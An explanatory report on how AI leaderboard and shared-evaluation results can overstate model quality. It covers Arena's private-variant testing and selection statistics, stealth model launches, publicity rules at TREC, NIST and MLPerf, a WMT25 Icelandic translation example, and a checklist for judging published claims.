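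Luck is unlikely to explain a drop of 30 places, since 38 points covered only nine places in Singh and colleagues' experiment. Voters did prefer the experimental model, so its score measured that model fairly. The score misled readers because they took it to describe a product they could use.

Singh and colleagues warned that Arena did not guarantee a match between the version on the leaderboard and the one available to the public. This problem is separate from best-of-k selection. If a company tested 27 variants and released the one that won, the score would be somewhat too high but would belong to the right model. A company could also test a single variant, publish an accurate score and then release a different version.

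### Arena's current rules

Arena has since tightened its rules on matching versions. Under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company may have a score on the leaderboard at launch, before general release, only if it confirms in writing that the model Arena tested is identical to the one it will release. The company must also promise publicly to release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the released version.

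These rules would have kept the experimental Maverick off the leaderboard. They still depend on someone noticing a mismatch, which is easier for a model that anyone can download than for one that runs on its maker's computers. The standing instructions a company gives its model can also change the model's answers. The version of Arena's policy dated 30 April 2026 let providers choose these instructions when Arena tested a public model. The current version does not mention the option.

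Arena has made its earlier practice on private variants explicit. Providers may test several variants before release, "subject to our system's constraints". Each variant gets at least 1,000 votes unless the provider withdraws it, and the provider then receives the results privately, along with conversation data to help it improve the model. A provider cannot stop the test of a public model once it has begun, and Arena publishes the score at the end. The policy does not require Arena or the provider to publish the scores of variants that stay private, or the number of them.

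Arena's main safeguard against lucky scores is to collect new votes after a model's release. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 such votes, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule covers every model with votes from before its release, but it requires "enough" new votes rather than 2,000.

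The effect of new votes depends on whether the old votes still count towards the score, which the policy doesn't specify. Suppose a company tests 27 identical variants with 1,000 votes each and picks the one with the highest score, which then receives 2,000 more votes. If Arena counts only the new votes, the 20-point gain disappears. If it counts all 3,000 equally, about 7 points remain, which is more than the 2-point lead that Claude Fable 5 had in September. The remaining gain shrinks as votes accumulate, so it matters most around launch, when companies publicise their scores.

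Arena's public list of retired models also follows a proposal by Singh and colleagues. Arena's rules on how often each model appears in battles have become vaguer. In the April version, Arena mentioned increased sampling for new and leading models, while in the current one it mentions only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

### How many hidden tries a lead can survive

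A reader who does not know how many variants a company tested cannot tell how much to subtract from its score. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead ask how many hidden variants a company could have tested before its published lead stopped being good evidence.

The method starts by assuming that the company has k variants, all exactly as good as a rival's system, and publishes the one with the highest score. It then calculates how large a lead would arise by luck only 5% of the time. A larger lead is evidence that at least one of the company's variants is better than the rival's system.

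The answer depends on how similar the variants' luck is, because choosing among versions that share their luck gains little. Yang and Chen express this as ρ, the correlation between two variants' scores. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the best variant leads the rival by more than m is

P(lead > m) = E[1 − Φ((m − G) / √(1 − ρ))^k].

G is the luck that affects every variant's lead equally, including the rival's good or bad luck. Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For a given G, the expression raised to the power k is the probability that all k leads are below m, and subtracting it from 1 gives the probability that at least one exceeds m. E is the average over the possible values of G.

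The table shows the lead a company would need if it had tested 27 variants, assuming each variant's score has a 0.5 correlation with the rival's.

| Correlation between variants | Lead needed, in standard errors | Equivalent number of unrelated tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 5 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14 |
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18 or 19 |
| No assumption (Bonferroni) | 2.90 | 27 |

Without any hidden variants, the company would need a lead of 1.645 standard errors, which is lower than the usual 1.96 because the test is for a difference in one direction only. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tries, works however correlated the variants' scores are, but it requires a larger lead than necessary when the variants are alike.

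### Which correlation to use

Variants of one model may look very similar even when chance affects their scores differently. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, and the GSM-8K mathematics test, which has 1,319. The correlation between two versions is about 0.9 when all the questions are pooled, but only 0.46 for their overall scores.

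The difference arises because both tests count equally toward the overall score. GSM-8K is small, so its result is much noisier and accounts for about 91% of the random variation in that score. The versions were also less correlated on mathematics, at 0.40. Most of the random variation therefore came from the test on which they were least alike, and a company would exploit that variation by choosing among its versions.

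The correlation of 0.46 for these five models depends on treating the choice of individual test questions as random. When Yang and Chen instead treated the choice of MMLU's 57 subjects as random, so that a different test might have had more law and less chemistry, the correlation rose to 0.92.

The correlation also depends on the kind of training. It was typically between 0.42 and 0.58 in most of the families that Yang and Chen trained on example answers, but 0.81 in a family trained to prefer some answers over others, which changed the model less. Outsiders rarely know how a company made its private variants, so measurements on public models can only suggest a plausible range for the correlation.

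Arena is close to the worst case for testing private versions and publishing the best. On a fixed test, identical models that answer the same way every time get the same score, so submitting one of them 27 times gains nothing. On Arena, the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B faced different prompts, opponents and voters, so chance affected each score separately. Yang and Chen estimated scores from 135,632 public battles among 52 models and found correlations near zero for pairs from the same company. This is partly built into the calculation, because the models in a pair appear in mostly separate battles, but private variants would also appear in mostly separate battles.

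In those data, most gaps between adjacent models near the top were too small to be significant even without a correction. For example, the experimental Llama 4 model led the next model by 1.0 standard errors. The gap between first and second place was 2.47 standard errors, which would be significant on its own but not after correcting for 27 hidden tries. Another gap, of 3.9 standard errors, remained significant after every correction.

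### An audit of 394 claims

Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of freely available models, using data on 395 models and 28,659 questions from six tests. They examined 394 claims that a model is better than the next one down from another provider.

They found that 391 of the 394 leads between adjacent models lacked statistical support, even assuming no private testing. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Small gaps are expected, because sorting 395 models by score puts nearly equal ones next to each other, and models far apart in the ranking may still differ clearly. But a one-place lead on this leaderboard is almost never evidence that the higher-ranked model is better, and on crowded leaderboards ordinary chance is a bigger problem than hidden variants.

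Hidden variants could matter for the three remaining claims. The third-ranked model's lead is 1.81 standard errors and loses support if its maker tried as few as three versions. The second-ranked model's lead is 3.26 standard errors and remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for 27 tries. The first-ranked model's lead is 2.61 standard errors, and its significance depends on how similar the hidden variants were. Yang and Chen call this relationship a sensitivity curve, and the next table gives four points on it for the first-ranked model's lead.

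| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Hidden tries the lead survives, simple calculation | Hidden tries, allowing for selection in the error estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 165 | 30 |

The last column is stricter because a company that picks its highest score may also happen to pick a variant whose estimated margin of error is too small. Under this calculation, the lead holds up after 27 tries only if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.849. Yang and Chen measured 12 public families of related models on the same leaderboard, and even in the most uniform family, the least similar pair had a correlation of only 0.792. The company's private variants could be more alike than that, but outsiders can't check.

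The method uses the lowest correlation in a family because a single unusual variant can score highest by chance. A family with 26 near-copies and one outlier would have a high average correlation, which would understate that risk.

The curve cannot show how many variants a company tested, or whether it tested any. The figure of 27 comes from Meta's use of Arena and is only a reference point on the Open LLM Leaderboard. That leaderboard's public records suggest that multiple tries are common. Organisations submitted six models on average, and 3.2% submitted at least 27, although many of these models were probably separate products rather than attempts at the same one.

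A lead that passes the test shows that one of the company's variants beats the rival, though not necessarily the published one, and a lead that fails may still be real. The calculation also assumes that the company decided which variants to test before it saw any scores. The guarantee no longer holds if the company used early results to design later variants, as a company that receives Arena's conversation data could.

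### Code names as a way to launch a product

In 2026, companies also used code names to introduce models to the public. In April, a video model called HappyHorse appeared without a company name on the Video Arena run by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. It ranked first, ahead of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0. A few days later, Alibaba confirmed that one of its teams had built it. *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), published by the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, describes this and several similar cases.

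Arena lists a model on its leaderboard only under its official name. HappyHorse had a public rank while its maker was unknown, so readers could not tell who stood to gain from the result or ask how many other versions the company had tried.

Other companies tested models under anonymous names on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Pony Alpha appeared there in February and turned out to be an early version of GLM-5, by the Chinese company Z.AI. Hunter Alpha, in March, was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, and Elephant Alpha, in April, came from Ant Group. OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have done the same.

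Ox Alpha followed on 20 August. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* page describes it as a "stealth model" from a provider that had chosen to stay anonymous, and it was free to use. Patrick Collison, the head of the payments company Stripe, called it "very impressive" (Constantin, *A free AI model is winning over developers*, 2026). People tried to identify its maker from technical clues, such as how it split text into pieces. Some suspected Z.AI and others Microsoft. On 27 August Z.AI said the model was its GLM-5.3-Flash (Yicai Global, *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha*, 2026).

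In an early result that circulated among developers, Ox Alpha solved about 8 of 10 software tasks, more than several well-known models. In a larger test, it solved about 63%. Both results are unofficial. They are consistent with each other, because with 8 successes in 10 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. But people are more likely to share a surprisingly good result than an ordinary one, so the first scores that circulate for an anonymous model will tend to be too high.

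A code name on OpenRouter also does not blind people as it does in an arena. Developers who tried Ox Alpha knew they were using a free new model of unknown origin, and that may have influenced their opinion as much as a brand would. 极客公园 argues that anonymity had become a form of marketing, since a company can claim its model once people like it and leave it unclaimed if they don't.

Users also had to trust a company they could not identify. According to OpenRouter, the provider kept users' prompts and the model's answers but did not train on them. The coding tool OpenCode, which offered the same model, told its users that nothing was kept. 极客公园 points out this contradiction and adds that a business would have trouble approving such a model for confidential code, since the model might disappear before the business could approve it.

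### Arena's paying customers

Arena's business of selling evaluations to the companies it ranks has grown quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reports that its annualised revenue (a year's income at the current pace) reached $100 million in June 2026, more than triple the December figure. The service, called AI Evaluations, began in September 2025 and provides detailed analyses of users' votes. Arena's chief executive acknowledges that this revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not guaranteed to recur.

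The investment research firm Sacra argues in *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* that Arena's paid service gives it a strong reason to stay neutral. The service uses the same voters and scoring as the public leaderboard, so any suspicion that Arena favours customers would make the service less valuable. By Sacra's count, Arena has run more than 300 tests of unreleased models and evaluated more than 400 public ones.

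Arena would lose a lot if customers stopped trusting its scores, which gives it a strong reason not to change votes or scores in a customer's favour but less reason to limit private testing. Private testing lets companies present themselves well without any tampering, and all the large ones can use it, so few of Arena's customers have reason to complain. If income grows with the amount of testing, a strict limit on variants could cost Arena money. There is no evidence that this incentive has influenced its rules, but outsiders should keep it in mind when Arena explains why it has no fixed limit.

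### Publishing every score or limiting the tries

Singh and colleagues accept that companies have good reasons to test in private. Votes from thousands of people are a better guide for choosing among candidate versions than the opinions of a company's own staff. Testing also lets the company find out before release that people dislike a version. Arena adds that visitors get to try models early and influence which ones companies release. Private testing could provide all these benefits even if companies disclosed how many versions they tested.

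The researchers' most important proposal is that Arena should permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. The top score would still be partly luck, but readers could compare it with the others and judge how much luck contributed. Companies might object to showing rivals their failed experiments, and some might move their tests to private panels, whose results the public wouldn't see. Arena could reduce both problems by waiting until after a model's launch to publish the scores, listing the variants by company under code names, and not describing how they differed.

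Singh and colleagues also propose limiting how many variants a provider can test privately, for example to three at a time. With 1,000 votes each, the best of three identical models gains about 8 points by chance, compared with 20 for the best of 27. A limit would also narrow the gap in how much data companies collect. But a company limited to three variants at a time can still test 27 in nine rounds, and it can use each round to improve the next. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to each launch, as Singh and colleagues suggest elsewhere. Even then, someone would have to decide whether two releases a month apart count as one launch.

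Scoring each released model only on votes cast after its release would deal with luck more directly. Companies could test as many variants as they liked without the luck in those tests carrying over to the published score. This would take relatively few votes, since Arena has collected more than 10 million in total and needs only 1,000 to list a model. But a company would have no score to announce on launch day, and it would still benefit from the extra training data and from choosing a model that suits Arena's voters.

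For those reasons Arena should also publish how many variants each company tested. It already has the number, and publishing it would reveal nothing about how the models work. Readers could then correct for the number of variants using Yang and Chen's method. If a company chose among 27 variants using the same votes that determine its published score, its lead over a rival on Arena would need to be about 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.6.

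## Stating a result in public

A company that does well in a shared evaluation usually wants to advertise the result. Organisers often restrict what the company may say, but it can follow every rule and still claim more than the test showed.

### What entrants may say

TREC, NIST's long-running evaluation of search systems, has some of the strictest rules on publicising results. Every entrant signs the *Agreement Concerning Dissemination of TREC Results*, and so does any organisation that wants access to the archive of results. TREC bans using the results in advertisements or in press releases to national or international media. Marketing leaflets, websites and local newsletters may mention a result if the claim is accurate, states the measure used and refers to the full proceedings. Entrants may not compare themselves with another named team on an individual test. For any other comparison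 between systems, they must run a significance test and report its outcome.

TREC's guide for newcomers, *TREC Lingo*, is stricter still. It rules out any use of results in advertising, recruiting or publicity, and explains that although TREC ranks the systems, "there is no such thing as 'winning' TREC". It does not say that the agreement lets an entrant mention a result on its website.

NIST (2024) sets similar rules for its speaker recognition evaluation, which tests whether software can tell if a recording contains a particular person's voice. Teams may publish their own scores but may not advertise their rank or claim to have won, even if they came first. NIST's summary charts leave out the teams' names. A team may identify its own entry, but needs another team's written consent to identify that team's entry or compare results with it by name.

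If teams identify only their own entries, a good team can take credit without embarrassing a weak one. This protects weak teams only partly, because each team that identifies itself leaves fewer teams that could have submitted the remaining entries. A team can also publish a chart with its own entry marked, which lets readers work out the rank it is not allowed to advertise.

NIST publishes team names in other evaluations. In a challenge on telephone speech, some teams appear on the leaderboard under a name and others under a code such as TEAM-QLSB-38. Participants may republish that leaderboard unaltered, but again they may not advertise their rank. In its GenAI challenges, NIST may publish teams' names and rankings, but the teams may not use the rankings in promotional material. NIST's *SRSE Participation Agreement*, which covers another evaluation, is less restrictive. It lets participants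 use the results for their own purposes once NIST has released them, if they add a set disclaimer.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, allows much more. It runs MLPerf, which measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models. Under the *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines*, a company may compare its result with a named competitor's if both come from compatible versions of the same benchmark. It must point out any difference in category, number of chips or review status. If MLCommons has not reviewed a result, the company must put "unverified" next to the score.

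| Evaluation | Publishing one's own score | Advertising one's rank | Naming a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Allowed, but not in advertisements | Banned | Banned for individual tests |
| NIST speaker recognition, 2024 | Allowed | Banned | Needs the rival's written consent |
| NIST GenAI | Allowed | Banned | In promotion, needs written permission from the rival and NIST |
| MLPerf | Allowed, with a label if unverified | No specific ban | Allowed if the results are compatible and the differences are clear |

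MLCommons also controls which numbers a company may combine. Entrants may calculate efficiency only from measured power, not from the chips' power ratings. In an example from the guidelines, one machine processes 1,000 frames a second on 500 watts and another processes 900 on 400 watts, which makes the second 12.5% more efficient. Their chips are rated at 250 and 150 watts, and using those ratings would raise the advantage to 50%.

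MLCommons is less permissive with AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots. Companies can practise on the benchmark, but MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish a practice result. Anyone who states a grade in public must use one that MLCommons has published and include the language, the version, the system's name and the date of retrieval. This stops companies from advertising the best of many practice runs, but it also stops independent researchers from publishing a bad one.

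### Reasons and penalties

TREC's organisers worry that incomplete or inaccurate publicity could damage the reputation of the conference or its participants and discourage people from entering. They also point out that TREC is not a product test. Its *Statement on Product Testing and Advertising* explains that a company may enter a research prototype instead of the system it sells, and that a team may deliberately make one part of its system worse to study another. A low score may therefore come from a useful experiment rather than a poor search engine.

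NIST also has a legal reason. A federal regulation bars advertisers from citing NIST reports in a way that implies NIST recommends a product.

TREC may exclude an organisation that breaks the terms or the spirit of its agreement. NIST bars offenders from later speaker evaluations until they commit to following the rules. MLCommons has more options, partly because it owns the MLPerf trademark. A company must remove offending material within three business days of a complaint from MLCommons. MLCommons can also demand corrections, criticise the company publicly or refuse its future results. If the company keeps breaking the rules, MLCommons may permanently mark its results as non-compliant. A permanent mark is probably a stronger deterrent than exclusion, which matters little to a company that has already had its publicity and does not plan to enter again.

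### What buyers lose

Publicity rules can keep useful comparisons from buyers. A bank that wants software to recognise callers' voices could learn a lot from NIST's charts if they named the suppliers. Without names, the bank depends on what each supplier chooses to reveal, and suppliers with poor results have good reason to withhold them. The rules may also favour large companies. A small firm that came first in a neutral test cannot advertise its rank, while a well-known rival can still advertise less trustworthy tests that it ran itself.

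TREC's defence is convincing for prototypes, since nobody can buy them. TREC also publishes its proceedings, including the teams' papers, so a determined buyer can still look up the results. The defence is much weaker when entrants submit products they sell.

NIST itself has started an evaluation that gives buyers more information. AITE, launched in July 2026, tests AI models on secret data. NIST (2026) plans a public leaderboard with each model's name, scores and margins of uncertainty. The results will also identify the organisation that submitted each model, according to NIST's *AITE Overview*. The first three tests cover quantum devices (641 items), human genome data (10,000 items) and images of public safety events (3,000 items). In its *FAQs*, NIST warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks.

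For products already on sale, labelled comparisons like MLPerf's seem better than a ban because they give buyers product names and the facts they need to question the comparison.

### What one Icelandic result supports

WMT25's ranking for English-to-Icelandic translation shows how easy it is to exaggerate a true result. These are its first eight rows.

| Row | System | Score | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
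| 1 | Human translation | 87.5 | 1 |
| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.6 | 2 |
| 3 | Erlendur | 68.3 | 3–4 |
| 4 | GPT-4.1 | 68.0 | 3–4 |
| 5 | Shy-hunyuan-MT | 63.2 | 5 |
| 6 | TowerPlus-9B | 57.4 | 6 |
| 7 | ONLINE-B | 51.8 | 7 |
| 8 | Claude 4 | 47.8 | 8–10 |

Erlendur, a translation system from the Icelandic company Miðeind, sends the text to the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet with entries from an English–Icelandic dictionary, then runs the translation through a separate model that corrects the grammar. ONLINE-B is one of the public translation services that WMT lists only under a code.

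Five professional translators did the scoring. Kocmi and colleagues told judges that 33 meant a flawed translation with significant issues and 66 meant a good one with only insignificant issues. Erlendur's average is therefore close to "good", and ONLINE-B's is about halfway between "flawed" and "good".

The result supports this sentence:

> At WMT25, a test held in summer 2025, professional translators scored translations of news, fiction, speech and social media texts from English into Icelandic. Erlendur's translations averaged 68.3 out of 100, and those of ONLINE-B, an unnamed online service, averaged 51.8.

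Miðeind could add that Erlendur shared places 3 and 4 with GPT-4.1 and that ONLINE-B came seventh. The 16.5-point gap between Erlendur and ONLINE-B is very unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking does not report a test of this pair, but each system from GPT-4.1 down to TowerPlus-9B is significantly better than the one just below it. Anyone can test the pair directly with the published judgments.

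An advertisement that replaced "ONLINE-B" with the name of a well-known product would claim more than the result supports, because the advertiser would be guessing which product the code name refers to, and the service may have improved since summer 2025.

"Erlendur is better at translation" is also too broad. The result covers one language pair in one direction, and Miðeind built several of Erlendur's features for that pair. ONLINE-B did well translating from English into Serbian, for which Erlendur has no human score.

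A claim about Icelandic in general has more support, because three extra tests also covered the language. Each test had at least one co-author of the WMT25 findings among its creators. Erlendur ranked second on legal terminology, third on sports and fourth on informal Reddit posts, while ONLINE-B ranked fifth, sixth and fifth on the same tests. Kocmi and colleagues advise caution with these ranks, because the tests differ in size and method and the rankings do not always account for margins of error.

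The claim "third best in the world" has two faults. A human translation is first in the table, so among machine systems Erlendur shares second and third place. More importantly, the judges read the work of only 18 machine systems. Another 15 had only automatic scores, including ONLINE-G, which beat both Erlendur and Gemini on legal terminology but came 31st on the Reddit posts. The evaluation also leaves out systems that nobody entered.

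### Checking a published claim

A reader can ask the same questions about any announcement, roughly in this order. A missing answer limits what the reader can conclude, though it rarely proves a claim false.

1. Which exact version took the test? Erlendur scored 68.3 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the newer Claude 4 scored 47.8 on its own, so "Claude's score in Icelandic" could mean either. If the company does not identify the version, the score may belong to a system that customers cannot get, as happened with Llama 4 Maverick.

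2. Who ran the system, and who scored it? Miðeind ran Erlendur, and WMT's organisers ran ONLINE-B. The judges came from the Árni Magnússon Institute in Iceland, which had entered a system of its own that came 11th. If an announcement leaves this out, the reader should assume that the company did both jobs and treat the score as its own estimate.

3. When was the test, and who had seen it before? The WMT25 texts were new in summer 2025, and the reference translations were still secret. Without a date and some account of secrecy, a high score may come from memory and tells the reader little about new material.

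4. How many attempts did the company make? WMT25's judges saw only each team's primary submission, so no team could choose its luckiest human score. If the number is unknown, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence. A lead as large as Erlendur's over ONLINE-B would survive a great many attempts.

5. What settings and tools did the system use? Erlendur had a dictionary and a grammar corrector, while the organisers gave Claude 4 a plain prompt. The 20-point gap between them therefore does not show that the older Claude model translates better. If the settings are missing, a buyer cannot tell whether the model or the setup earned the score, or what it would cost to get the same quality.

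6. How uncertain is the score? Erlendur's 0.3-point lead over GPT-4.1 is not significant. If a company reports neither a margin of error nor a significance test, the reader should treat a small lead as a tie.

7. Which competitors are absent? If the company doesn't explain how it chose them, "best" means only "best of the systems in this table".

8. Who paid for the test? Several partners sponsored WMT25, with a different one for each language pair. A sponsor does not make a result wrong. But if the reader doesn't know who paid, the result deserves much less trust unless outsiders can check the outputs and judgments, as they can at WMT.

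### How often people disclose these facts

Parra Escartín and colleagues published the best-known survey of shared evaluations in 2021, but they collected the answers in spring 2017, before large language models. They received 175 responses and analysed 167, of which 138 came from people who had taken part in a shared task.

Seventy per cent of those participants tended to report positive rather than negative results. When asked how often organisers made clear whether annotators could also enter, 66% leaned towards "never", although many said they were unsure. Most respondents gave middling answers on whether teams shared enough about their systems. Some found companies and government teams more secretive than others, and some blamed the lack of detail on page limits, which can be as low as four pages. In a separate question, 64% saw a lack of replicability in some shared tasks.

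These figures describe people's impressions, which nobody checked against published papers. The researchers recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

Of the 36 teams at WMT25, 33 supplied information about their systems. The organisers also added 24 systems, and seven of these, all closed commercial systems, have no published size. Contest organisers can require a description from entrants, but not from a company that did not enter.

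Audits of model developers and benchmarks have found larger gaps. *Language Model Developers Should Report Train-Test Overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) examined 30 developers and found that only nine let the public know how much of their test material was also in their training data. Four of them released the training data, and five published their own figures. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 AI benchmarks and found that most did not report whether differences in scores were statistically significant. Without those two facts, a reader cannot answer the third and sixth questions on the list.

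Draft US government guidance recommends that evaluators report margins of error and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. The guidance comes from CAISI, NIST's centre for testing advanced AI.

### Whether competitions are the best evidence

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), a group from Kaggle, argue that contests should count for more than other tests in a position paper, *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*. They argue that older methods of testing do not suit generative models, which can receive almost any input and often have no single correct output. They consider leaked test material the most serious problem. Contest organisers have defended against cheating for years, so they already have ways to prevent leaks, and the group urges the field to make more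 use of contest results.

The argument is strong when applied to leaks, because WMT's yearly tests and Kaggle's private scores both make it hard to win with memorised answers. Kaggle runs such contests and so has an interest in the conclusion, but that does not affect the reasoning.

A test that nobody has seen can still measure the wrong thing. WMT25's automatic ranking for Icelandic used new texts and put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human judges put the system fifth, 24 points below the human translation.

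Contests may also reward resources and tuning as much as good ideas. In the survey by Parra Escartín and colleagues, 81% of respondents agreed that well-resourced groups have an unfair advantage. Two thirds said they tended to tune their systems to the contest's metric rather than to real use, and several defended this by saying that people enter contests to win. A few said shared tasks should not be competitions at all, which is close to TREC's view.

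TREC's warning about prototypes also makes it harder to choose a product from contest results. TREC's organisers believe that the controls needed for a fair product test conflict with the freedom researchers need to experiment. A well-run contest provides very good evidence that a system did not simply memorise the answers, but whether the system suits a buyer depends on that buyer's own texts, budget and tolerance for mistakes. A trial on a few dozen of the buyer's documents may settle that better than another ranking.
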